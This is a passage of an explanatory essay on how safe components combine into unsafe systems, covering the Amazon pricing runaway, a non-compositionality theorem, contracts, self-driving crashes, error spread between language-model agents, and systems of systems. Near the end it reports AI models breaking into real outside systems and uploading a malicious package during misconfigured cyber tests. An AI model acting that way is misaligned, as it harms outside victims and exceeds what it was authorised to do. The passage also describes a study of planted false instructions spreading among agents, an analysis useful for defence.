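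A case from 2011 shows the mechanism with simple numbers and no machine learning. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Eisen (2011) describes how a member of his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen watched the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Both rules made some commercial sense. Profnath probably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed to charge more.

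If bordeebook's price is P at the start of a round, then at the end of the round it is

P × 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268 × P.

The price rose by about 27% a day, doubling roughly every three days. Eisen saw one round raise it from just under $2.8 million to $3,536,675.57. It peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath noticed the price. The next day profnath's price was $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. If both sellers had left their rules running from there, the price would have returned to its peak in 51 days.

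Each round multiplies the price by the product of the two multipliers. The price grows without limit if that product exceeds 1, stays the same if it equals 1, and shrinks toward zero if it is less than 1. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% was enough to make the price grow without limit.

Neither seller would have found this by testing its own rule against a fixed price. If the rival charges $100, one rule gives $99.83 and the other $127.06, and both look reasonable. This is about as weak as emergence can be, since the product of the two multipliers predicts the outcome. But calculating it requires knowing both, and each seller presumably knew only its own.

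### Interactions among three components

Suppose the benefits office adds a tool that freezes changes of address while staff check a claimant's identity. The office tests it separately with each existing tool. The freeze sometimes causes the letter-writing tool to send a letter to an old address, which is a nuisance but costs nobody any money. The freeze has no effect with the 21-day clock, because only a letter starts the clock. The letter-writing tool and the clock work well enough together when addresses are up to date. But with all three running, a claimant who has just moved never sees the letter, and the payment stops.

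In the general pattern Rushby describes, engineers verify that components A and B together have one required property, and that A and C together have another. Then something C does, perhaps the way it breaks down, disturbs the interaction between A and B, even though each component meets its own specification. He says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete airplanes and engines. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because twenty components form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million combinations of all sizes.

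### Spera's theorem

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. He represents a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule has preconditions (capabilities the system must already have) and an effect (a capability it then gains).

The proof needs only three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden. For example, u1 could be reading claimants' medical records, u2 sending messages outside the agency, and f sending those records outside the agency. The only rule is that a system with both u1 and u2 can do f.

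To find out what a system can reach, Spera computes its closure. He starts with the capabilities it has, applies every rule whose preconditions are all present, adds the effects to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. An agent with only u1 or only u2 can't use the rule, so its closure is just the capability it started with. Both agents are safe by this definition, since neither closure contains f. If they work together, the rule applies and the closure of the pair is u1, u2 and f, so the pair is unsafe.

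Two agents that are each safe alone can't together reach a forbidden capability f if every rule for gaining a capability has a single precondition. Any capability the pair reaches then traces back, one step at a time, to a single capability that one of them had at the start. If the pair could reach f, that agent could have reached f by itself and would not have passed as safe. The failure therefore depends on rules with several preconditions.

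Having a single precondition differs from Leveson's condition about examining interactions in pairs. A tester who checked components in pairs would find the problem with Spera's two agents but miss a rule with three preconditions, such as the combination of letter, clock and frozen address.

Spera then measured how common joint dependencies are in 900 recorded or planned sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several earlier results together. The share was 47.4% in the first benchmark and 36.5% in the second. A program inferred the dependencies in the first benchmark, and two people checked a tenth of those cases with substantial agreement. Spera planned to repeat the analysis on two more benchmarks but had no results from them.

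The 42.6% figure means that the structure the theorem requires is common, so a safety check that follows only single-step dependencies would misrepresent many real systems. It does not mean that the combinations it counts were harmful. Most useful work involves joint dependencies. In Spera's example, a travel agent can book a flight only once it has both a price and a visa check.

Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. Logicians have known since the 1970s that rules with several preconditions behave like this, and computer security specialists have long studied attackers who combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. He claims that applying the mathematics to AI agents is new. He also has a commercial interest, because he works for the company Minerva CQ and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods.

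Readers can check Spera's central theorem themselves by working through three capabilities and one rule. That matters because another of the paper's results looks wrong. Spera classifies deciding whether a given combination is a minimal dangerous one as coNP-complete, which would mean that no known method can do it quickly. But the check only requires computing the closure of the combination, then the closure with each member left out in turn, and Spera's own algorithm does that quickly.

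The model also assumes that a new component can add capabilities but never remove them, and therefore that adding one can never make a system safer. This leaves out safeguards that matter to engineers, such as the separate shutdown system that Bye wants alongside the AI controller in a nuclear plant. The theorem refutes premise 3 as a general law, but it doesn't show that assemblies usually become more dangerous as they grow.

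### How safe parts can make a safe whole

Computer scientists use assume-guarantee reasoning to draw sound conclusions about a whole system from checks on its parts. For each component, engineers write a contract that states an assumption about what the component will receive from its surroundings and a guarantee about what it will do if the assumption holds.

Rushby (2007), in *Accidental Systems*, states the rule for two components. If A guarantees P assuming that B ensures Q, and B guarantees Q assuming that A ensures P, then A and B together guarantee both. He remarks that this "looks circular, but it is sound". The rule holds when both guarantees hold at the start and each component keeps its guarantee for at least one step longer than the other has kept its own. Neither can then be the first to break its guarantee, so neither ever does.

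The booksellers could have used this method. Suppose both want to keep the book's price at or below $200. Profnath can guarantee a price of at most $199.66, assuming that bordeebook charges at most $200. But if profnath charges $199.66, bordeebook's rule gives $253.69, which violates profnath's assumption. A higher ceiling doesn't help, because bordeebook would exceed any ceiling by the same 27%. The contracts fail to fit whenever the product of the multipliers is above 1, which is also the condition for a runaway. If bordeebook's rule also caps its price at $200, the contracts fit. Each seller can then test its own rule alone, and the ceiling holds for both.

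Premise 3 becomes true if it is amended to say, roughly, that an assembly has the guaranteed properties when every component meets its guarantee whenever its assumption holds, and the other components' guarantees satisfy that assumption.

However, it has only those properties. Rushby points out in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that a system can satisfy every requirement its engineers verified and still fail because they never thought of another requirement. For example, the benefits office might prove that each letter quotes the right figures and goes to the address on file, but never require that the claimant receive it.

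The reasoning also assumes that components have no connections except the ones in their contracts. Rushby gives the example of a hospital where an X-ray can't get to the operating room because payroll traffic has clogged the network. Aircraft makers use specialized operating systems and data networks to keep functions strictly apart and prevent this kind of interference. Some connections cannot be removed. For example, two medical devices attached to the same patient interact through the patient's body, and the designers of each may know nothing about how the other device affects the patient.

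### Why learned components are hard to put under contract

Some contracts for AI agents are easy to write. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes one for an agent that handles refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. Ordinary software can check every refund against that limit.

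A contract is much harder to write for the kind of task that people want a learned model to do. The payslip reader in the benefits office should return the claimant's monthly pay, assuming that the payslip is legible and reasonably normal. But engineers have no exact definition of a normal payslip. They trained the model on examples because they couldn't write down the rules, and they have the same difficulty writing down the contract's assumption.

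Engineers can settle for a guarantee that holds with a given probability. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines such contracts. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose them for agents built on language models. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if they need it. One layer checks that the plan follows the instructions and the home's policies. Another checks that conditions in the building allow it, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third limits the robot's speed and force. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

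If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three hold is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. For three layers at 99% each, that is at least 97%, whether or not their failures are related. But Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a satisfactory way to get the three probabilities.

The standard statistical methods assume independent samples, but each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it. Engineers also have to estimate every probability again when a developer updates the language model, even if the wording of the contracts stays the same. They may have to do the same when the surroundings change, for instance when the home admits residents with different needs.

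There is also no good measure of how badly a learned component has broken a contract. If a motor exceeds its speed limit by 1%, engineers can often calculate that the consequences will be slightly worse. They can't do this with language, because a tiny change in wording can reverse the meaning, as when "stop the payment unless she replies" becomes "stop the payment even if she replies." Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts that weaken gradually as the assumptions fail, but they note that this requires a way to measure distance between meanings, which does not exist for language models. Their proposal also covers only single agents, and they leave open how to handle several agents that can mislead one another.

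Engineers can partly avoid these difficulties by relying on a component that depends very little on how the learned ones behave. In the care robot, the limit on force can come from a physical model of the arm, separate from the language model, so that it works even when the plan is bad. The benefits office could program its payment software so that no payment stops until a caseworker has opened the file. That guarantee would hold whatever mistakes the payslip reader or the classifier made, but it would not ensure that the caseworker read the file.

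## Failures at the interfaces between components

A component's job can be bounded without its effects being known, contrary to premise 1 of the argument, which infers known effects from a bounded job. In the invented benefits office, the effects of the classifier's scores can change while its job stays the same. A score of 60 has no effect while the threshold is 70, but it triggers a letter if the director lowers the threshold to 50. If the city's housing department starts using the same scores to choose tenants for inspection, that score may also lead to a home inspection.

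A component's effects therefore depend on its interfaces, and an interface can fail even when the components on both sides work as intended.

### Five kinds of interface failure

Two components may interpret the same output differently. Suppose the payslip reader returns take-home pay, while the tax authority's records show pay before deductions. Both figures are correct, but the matching software will find a discrepancy for almost everyone who pays tax.

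An output may also come at the wrong time or be out of date. If an employer files its records a month late, the office may compare April's payslip with March's earnings. In a car, much shorter delays matter. At 45 miles an hour, a car covers about 20 meters in a second, so if its measured distance to a parked truck is half a second old, it is off by about 10 meters.

Components can lose information about uncertainty when they pass results to each other. Suppose a payslip is smudged, and the language model puts a 70% chance on $2,350 and a 30% chance on $2,850. If the interface has room for only one figure, the matching software receives $2,350 and treats it like a figure from a perfect scan. If the errors are independent, a conclusion that needs three such readings to be right has only a 34% chance of being sound, and nobody downstream can see this. Thresholds also discard uncertainty. Even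 if exactly 81 of every 100 claimants with a score of 81 had been overpaid, all 100 would get the same letter.

A case's history can also get lost between components. In March, a caseworker may find a good explanation for a discrepancy in a claimant's figures. If the classifier receives only the current month's figures, it will give the same discrepancy the same score in April, and another letter will go out.

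Finally, a component may depend on an unstated assumption about its surroundings. The 21-day limit for replies depends on the mail arriving within a few days. During a postal strike, claimants could lose their payments before they see the letter, even though nobody has changed the software.

Tests of single components tend to miss these failures because testers choose the inputs and share the designers' assumptions. Someone who tests the matching software only on pairs of pre-tax figures won't find the problem with take-home pay.

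### Two accidents without a faulty part

Interface failures don't require machine learning. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 during its descent. In Leveson's account, the lander's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded. This noise was normal, and the legs were working properly. But the software engineers had been working from information that such signals meant the lander had touched down, so the software shut off the engines and the lander crashed.

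The software took any signal from the legs to mean that they had reached the ground, but unfolding the legs could produce the same signal. The legs and the software each met their specifications, so a tester would have passed both. The software could have ignored signals from the unfolding, but only if its programmers had known to expect them.

The pilot and the software also interpreted a command differently in the Navy test in which the software fired a live missile instead of a dummy. The pilot meant "fire this missile", but the software carried it out as "hit that target" and chose the missile in the better position, a feature that pilots might want in combat.

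Sturdier legs and error-free code would not have prevented the lander's crash, and Leveson concludes that engineering methods for preventing component failures have no effect on accidents like these.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Learned components add a difficulty because their outputs can be wrong or change from one moment to the next, and engineers have to decide how the rest of the chain should respond. A fatal crash in 2018 shows how much can depend on those decisions.

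On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

The car was a Volvo with Uber's equipment added. It detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted where the object would go. It based the prediction on the usual goal of objects in that class, such as following the lane, and on the object's earlier positions (its tracking history). If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed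 or direction.

Whenever an object's classification changed, however, the software stopped using its tracking history and treated it as a new object. An object classified as "other" had no goal either, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. The car's data show the effect:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
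| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

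Together, the recorded positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road, whatever it was. But the software cleared the position history each time it changed the object's label. When it kept a label long enough to predict movement, it predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along its lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

The interface also contained an assumption about where people cross, because the designers had not given objects classified as pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. Others at Uber knew that jaywalking was common. The company trained its operators to watch for it, using motorized dummies on a closed course, and operators said they routinely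 encountered jaywalkers.

### The rules for emergency braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration of gravity, or changing the braking faster than 5 meters per second cubed. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to go from zero to the maximum, longer than the 1.2 seconds left before impact.

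In an emergency, the software first suppressed braking for one second. Uber added this delay because the system was prone to false alarms, and braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there is also dangerous. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or find another path, and the operator could take over. However, the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

If the hazard was still there afterward, the software would brake up to its limit when that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the collision less severe. In Tempe it was too late to prevent the collision, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

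Volvo had also built its own emergency braking into the car. Each system could work alone, but the two companies considered them incompatible, so the engineers had Volvo's switch off whenever Uber's was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real car might have done worse. But a British research center recreated the situation on a test track with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

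After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. It also began keeping an object's tracking history when its classification changed, added jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians, removed the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision. In Uber's simulation, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes at once, along with a better classifier, so it doesn't show that keeping the tracking history alone would have been enough.

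### Who or what decided not to brake

The design relied on the operator to step in, which made her the car's review point, a place in a chain where a person can examine and change what passes through. But she was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and didn't look up until about one second before it. The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

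The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also faults Uber for assessing risks and supervising operators poorly. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two to one. The NTSB considers the operator's distraction typical of people who monitor reliable machines, a problem closely related to automation bias.

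The operator could have prevented the crash, but until the last second she didn't know there was anything to brake for, so it would be odd to say that she decided not to brake.

No component rejected braking during the first 4.4 seconds after the car detected the woman. The planning software did not brake because the predictions it received put her outside the car's path. The changing classifications and the rule that discarded her tracking history had largely determined those predictions.

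In the last 1.2 seconds, the planner had the right prediction, but two rules prevented hard braking. One was the delay, and the other ruled out hard braking for a collision that the car could no longer avoid. If a decision is the point at which an outcome becomes fixed, the software made this one by applying rules that Uber's engineers had chosen long before.

The engineers might claim to have reviewed the decision in advance, as a householder does when setting a thermostat. They could have said what the second rule would do when a crash was unavoidable and a person was in the road, but not how often the rest of the chain would notice people too late. They were counting on an attentive operator to be braking by then, and the software didn't check whether she was. Uber also dropped both rules after the crash, so this case changed its engineers' minds. By the standard for approved rules, nobody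 had reviewed the decision.

The software should have recognized a pedestrian, but Uber was testing an unfinished system and had every reason to expect mistakes. The NTSB faulted the company for not managing that risk. This was more than an ordinary component failure because the interface made the classifier's uncertainty more harmful. If the classifier had called the woman a bicycle for five seconds straight, the system would at least have built up a record of where she was going.

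### The Cruise robotaxi

Five years later, on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. According to a statement by Cruise, it classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one and "pulled forward approximately 20 feet", dragging her underneath it.

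Cruise described the rule behind this in a recall notice. After a collision, the car would either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape along the side, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But according to the notice, the rule could go wrong if the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it.

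In an analysis commissioned by Cruise, the engineering firm Exponent found that the woman fell out of view of the car's lidar-based detection and that a wheel ran over her before the car first stopped (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*).

One component made a mistake here by classifying a frontal impact as a side impact. But the label was also the wrong input for the pull-over rule, where it was used to determine whether the car could safely move. "Side impact" only describes where something touched the car, and a person can be under a car after either kind of impact. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

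The next interface failure was between people, when Cruise briefed officials about the accident. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told them. According to the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the briefings the next day, but in most of those briefings Cruise's staff didn't mention it. They planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, so the officials didn't know what to ask. The report relies mainly on employees' recollections and company documents, and the investigators did not interview the officials. California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging and suspended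 its permit for driverless cars.

### How errors travel between AI agents

Conventional programs usually exchange data in a fixed format, such as an amount in dollars. AI agents built on language models mostly send one another ordinary prose. Prose is flexible, but it can make a guess look just like an established fact, and the next agent may build on the guess.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim as an infection. An agent is infected if it asserts the claim or relies on it. The model has three main quantities:

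- The transmission rate, β, is the chance that an infected agent passes the claim to an agent that reads its output, in one round of messages.
- The correction rate, δ, is the chance that an infected agent drops the claim in a round.
- The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. It is the largest eigenvalue, ignoring sign, of the table that records which agents read which. If every agent reads the same number of others, ρ is simply that number.

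While few agents are infected, the level of infection multiplies in each round by about

1 − δ + βρ.

It grows if this factor is above 1, which means if βρ is greater than δ.

Suppose β is 0.2 and δ is 0.3. Two agents that read each other have a spectral radius of 1, so the factor is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, and errors fade. Adding a third agent with the same β and δ, so that each agent reads two others, raises the spectral radius to 2 and the factor to 1 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1, and errors spread. If each agent starts with a 1% chance of holding the false claim, after ten rounds that chance is about 0.35% in the pair and 2.6% in the group of three.

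The criterion concerns errors that compound through feedback, so it is of little use for a one-way chain like the benefits office, where no component reads the output of a later one and the spectral radius is zero. A mistake can still pass from one end of the chain to the other. If each of the three handovers from the payslip reader to the letter lets a wrong figure through 90% of the time, the error reaches the letter 73% of the time.

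Xie and colleagues tested six widely used software frameworks for running groups of agents. They planted an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, even in some groups where one agent had the role of reviewer. When the researchers fitted their model to different network shapes, the transmission rate was between 0.37 and 0.92, while the correction rate never exceeded 0.025, meaning that agents hardly ever corrected the error once they had accepted it.

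How far an error spread depended on where it started. In the LangGraph framework, a coordinating agent exchanges messages with the workers. An error planted in the coordinator spread to the whole group, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of it.

These results probably exaggerate how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because agents have good reason to trust their own instructions. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim into the messages between agents. In the LangChain framework, it corrupted the final result in at most 3.3% of runs on any of three kinds of task. When they presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it succeeded in 85% to 97% of runs.

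Their proposed remedy directly addresses lost uncertainty. A program between the agents splits each message into single claims, compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed, and sends back any that contradict the record. In its lightest setting, the program marks claims it can't settle as uncertain and passes them on without adding them to the record. In every setting, it kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

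### What the figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, is the source of the often-quoted figures that errors grow 17.2-fold when agents work independently and 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinates them. The study compared single agents with four kinds of agent group, giving all arrangements the same tools and instructions and matching their computing budgets. Its current version covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, up from 180 originally.

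The current version distinguishes two measures of error. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are "trace-level", and estimate how much extra work arises from coordination failures, based on the text that agents produce along the way. Task-level error is the share of tasks a group fails, divided by the share a single agent fails. The paper puts this at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Its average success rates imply an even smaller effect:

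| Arrangement | Trace-level figure | Tasks completed | Task error relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus direct exchange | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The independent agents failed 63% of their tasks, while a single agent failed 53%, so 17.2 greatly overstates the growth in wrong answers.

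The figure 17.2 also comes from agents that worked independently, not in a chain. They never saw one another's work, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. Although Kim and colleagues write of "unchecked error propagation", no error could pass from one of these agents to another. In their statistical model, the trace-level figure had no significant effect on success once they accounted for the other differences between arrangements.

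Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Groups with a central coordinator did 81% better than single agents on financial analysis, where one agent could study regulatory filings while another followed the news. On a Minecraft planning task, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, and groups of independent agents did 70% worse. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A coordinated group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

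Kim and colleagues also looked for context omission, in which an agent overlooks something established earlier that it needs for the current step. The rate was 24.1% among independent agents and 8.3% with a central coordinator that pulled the findings together, so a well-placed interface can catch errors. But interfaces also introduced errors of their own, such as misread messages and conflicts over who was doing what. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% with a coordinator alone and 12.4% when the agents also exchanged messages directly.

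### A simulation connected to the internet

In all these cases, someone relied on an assumption that nobody had checked. People can also state an assumption openly and still get it wrong. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulated environment, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

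The models were given instructions and a network connection that didn't match, so an attack that would have been harmless in the simulation had real victims. Anthropic blames the models' behavior as well as the misconfiguration. It judged that behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

These models were general agents given a narrow task, so the incidents are not evidence that narrow tools are dangerous. The mistaken connection expanded the models' authority without anyone deciding to expand it. A simple program that scans computers for known weaknesses would have reached real machines through the same connection. It could have done less harm there, but it would have had no chance of noticing that the machines were real.

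## Systems of systems and the loss of operational independence

After the Tempe crash, Uber could change how its classification, prediction and braking rules fitted together because it owned all of them. It needed Volvo's cooperation only for the brakes. Many chains of components have no single owner. A tax authority's records feed a benefits office's software, or a credit agency's score feeds a bank's software, and neither organization can change the other's part. Engineers call this kind of assembly a system of systems. Different owners run its parts, called constituent systems, and each part could work usefully alone.

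### Maier's two criteria

*Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) gives the usual definition of a system of systems, which requires both operational and managerial independence. Constituent systems have operational independence if they can still do useful work when detached from the others. They have managerial independence if their owners actually run them for their own purposes, even while they are part of the whole.

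Maier's main example is air defense. A missile's motor, body and sensor are useless apart, so a missile is an ordinary system, however complicated. A network of radars, missile batteries and command centers is a system of systems if each part can and does operate alone. It stops being one if a single owner runs it and "carefully expunges any redundancy" that lets the parts work separately. The classification therefore depends partly on how people own and run the equipment.

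Engineers often add three further traits, but they disagree about whether these are required: emergent behavior, geographic spread, and evolutionary development, meaning gradual change as owners add, upgrade or withdraw their parts. Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo (2024), in *Looking back and forward*, write that researchers have converged on requiring all five. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, treats only Maier's two criteria as decisive. Maier explicitly rejected geographic spread as a test, because a whole air defense system can fit on one warship. His view seems better for AI chains, since two companies' models may run in the same data center and still be managed separately.

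### Who has authority over the whole

Maier distinguished three types of system of systems by how much central control they have, and Dahmann and Baldwin added the "acknowledged" type in 2008. Suppose the invented benefits office exchanges data with the tax authority and the city's housing department. The arrangement could take any of the four forms:

| Type | Who has authority over the whole | The benefits example |
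|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager who can give orders | One ministry runs all three bodies for a common purpose |
| Acknowledged | A designated manager with a budget, who must negotiate changes with the owners | A coordinator oversees the data exchange, but each body controls its own software |
| Collaborative | The owners jointly, by voluntary agreement | The three bodies agree on a data format and keep to it while it suits them |
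| Virtual | Nobody, and there is no agreed purpose | The housing department starts using the fraud scores because it can get them |

The software engineer Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, objects that "directed" suggests more control than any organization really has, because managers always have to negotiate. He would classify these systems by how they are governed. A single organization may govern the whole, or the owners may set up a voluntary body and agree that its decisions bind them. In what he calls a coalition, the owners cooperate informally. For example, the managers of a data feed would not change its format without notice, although no formal rule stops them.

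Maier warns that builders who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will overestimate their control and count on cooperation that doesn't reliably happen. In a virtual system, new purposes can appear at any time. Scientists designed the World Wide Web to exchange research data, but other people soon used it for commerce, politics and crime.

The owners may not know that they have formed a system of systems. SEBoK describes "accidental" ones that people recognize only when something makes them important. A small example is the two booksellers whose pricing rules drove the price of a book about flies to $23 million.

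### Which AI chains qualify

Maier wrote long before anyone built chains of language models, so applying his criteria to them takes some interpretation. The vision, planning and control components of a self-driving car do not form a system of systems, because they have one owner and are of little use separately. The benefits office's four tools do not form one either, because even though the payslip reader could do useful work elsewhere, nobody runs it for a separate purpose.

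A group of AI agents is also an ordinary system if one team sets it up and runs it, as Bajaj and colleagues did with their four agents that judged credit applications. The number of agents and their capability make no difference. Agents that different companies run for their own ends, and that bargain with one another, are a system of systems. So are SCHUFA and the banks that use its scores, because SCHUFA has other customers and a bank could assess an applicant in some other way.

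A chain that depends on a rented language model is harder to classify. If the benefits office cancels its contract, the supplier keeps serving its other customers, but the office can no longer read payslips. Only the supplier has kept its operational independence, and it also decides when to update the model.

Maier describes a similar problem with the International Space Station. National space agencies developed its components largely independently, but most of the components could do little alone. The partners therefore depended on one Russian component to keep the whole station in orbit, and they had limited influence over whether it would arrive on time.

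### How joining systems removes independence

Maier argues that a system of systems always costs more than a single system built for the same purpose, because parts that can work alone must duplicate some of one another's functions. Managers can save money by removing the duplicates, but this makes the parts less independent. Once the tax authority's data arrives every night, for example, the benefits office may close the team that used to ask employers for pay records. If the data later turns out to be wrong, the office has no other way to find out what people earn.

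Engineers may also disable a duplicate because it gets in the way, as they did with Volvo's emergency braking in the Uber test car.

Operators can also lose their independent information about events. When the benefits office and the tax authority collected pay figures separately, agreement between them was evidence that a figure was right. If both now use the tax authority's figure, they will agree even when it is wrong. The loss is easy to overlook because staff may still see two screens with different logos.

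Tight coupling may also prevent operators from disconnecting in time. In a tightly coupled system, the connections are so fast or rigid that a disturbance in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. *Towards Safe and Secure Systems of Systems* (Kobetski and Axelsson, 2017) examines truck platoons, in which trucks follow a leader at very short distances, largely automatically, to save fuel. Each truck can leave the platoon and drive alone. But at 50 miles an hour, a truck covers a 10-meter gap in less than half a second. A driver who notices the truck ahead braking can override the controls, but will probably be too late to respond.

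### The people between separate systems

Integrating separately run organizations can remove review without anyone deciding to end it, because people often handled the exchanges between them and could catch mistakes. Suppose a benefits clerk wanted to check someone's earnings and wrote to the tax authority, where another clerk looked up the record and wrote back. Either clerk might notice that the record belonged to another person with the same name. A nightly data transfer sends the same information without involving either clerk. The managers who introduce it may think of it only as a cheaper way to move information, because neither clerk had the title of reviewer.

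This is an inference, not an established finding, but some engineers have raised a similar concern. *The “rise of the machine” and the need for a System-of-Systems safety* (German, Mitchell and Brownsword, 2017) draws on work in energy, rail, defense, aerospace and information technology. It warns that the push to digitize systems of systems may end in "the removal of skilled people from positions of control". Its examples are driverless trains, cars, aircraft and submersibles, so the warning is more about operators than about clerks who pass on information.

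In Kobetski and Axelsson's truck platoon design, a central route manager would send trucks requests to form or dissolve a platoon. The design did not settle whether the driver had to authorize each request or the truck's controller could accept it automatically. A programmer who chose automatic acceptance would have removed a review point, perhaps without realizing it. Kobetski and Axelsson also imagine a platoon crossing a border between two route managers. If the first manager's order to dissolve arrives late, the second may treat the matter as already handled.

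But the people between systems were not always reviewers. A clerk who copies figures all day and has no power to stop a case doesn't meet the conditions for review, and copying by hand introduces mistakes. When these people did meet the conditions, the organization may discover their value only after they have gone, because nobody recorded their corrections as part of the job.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

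The American Patriot system fires missiles from the ground to shoot down other missiles. In the Iraq war of 2003, its assignment was to stop ballistic missiles, but Patriot batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defense a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine did damage.

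But Patriots also fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy system.

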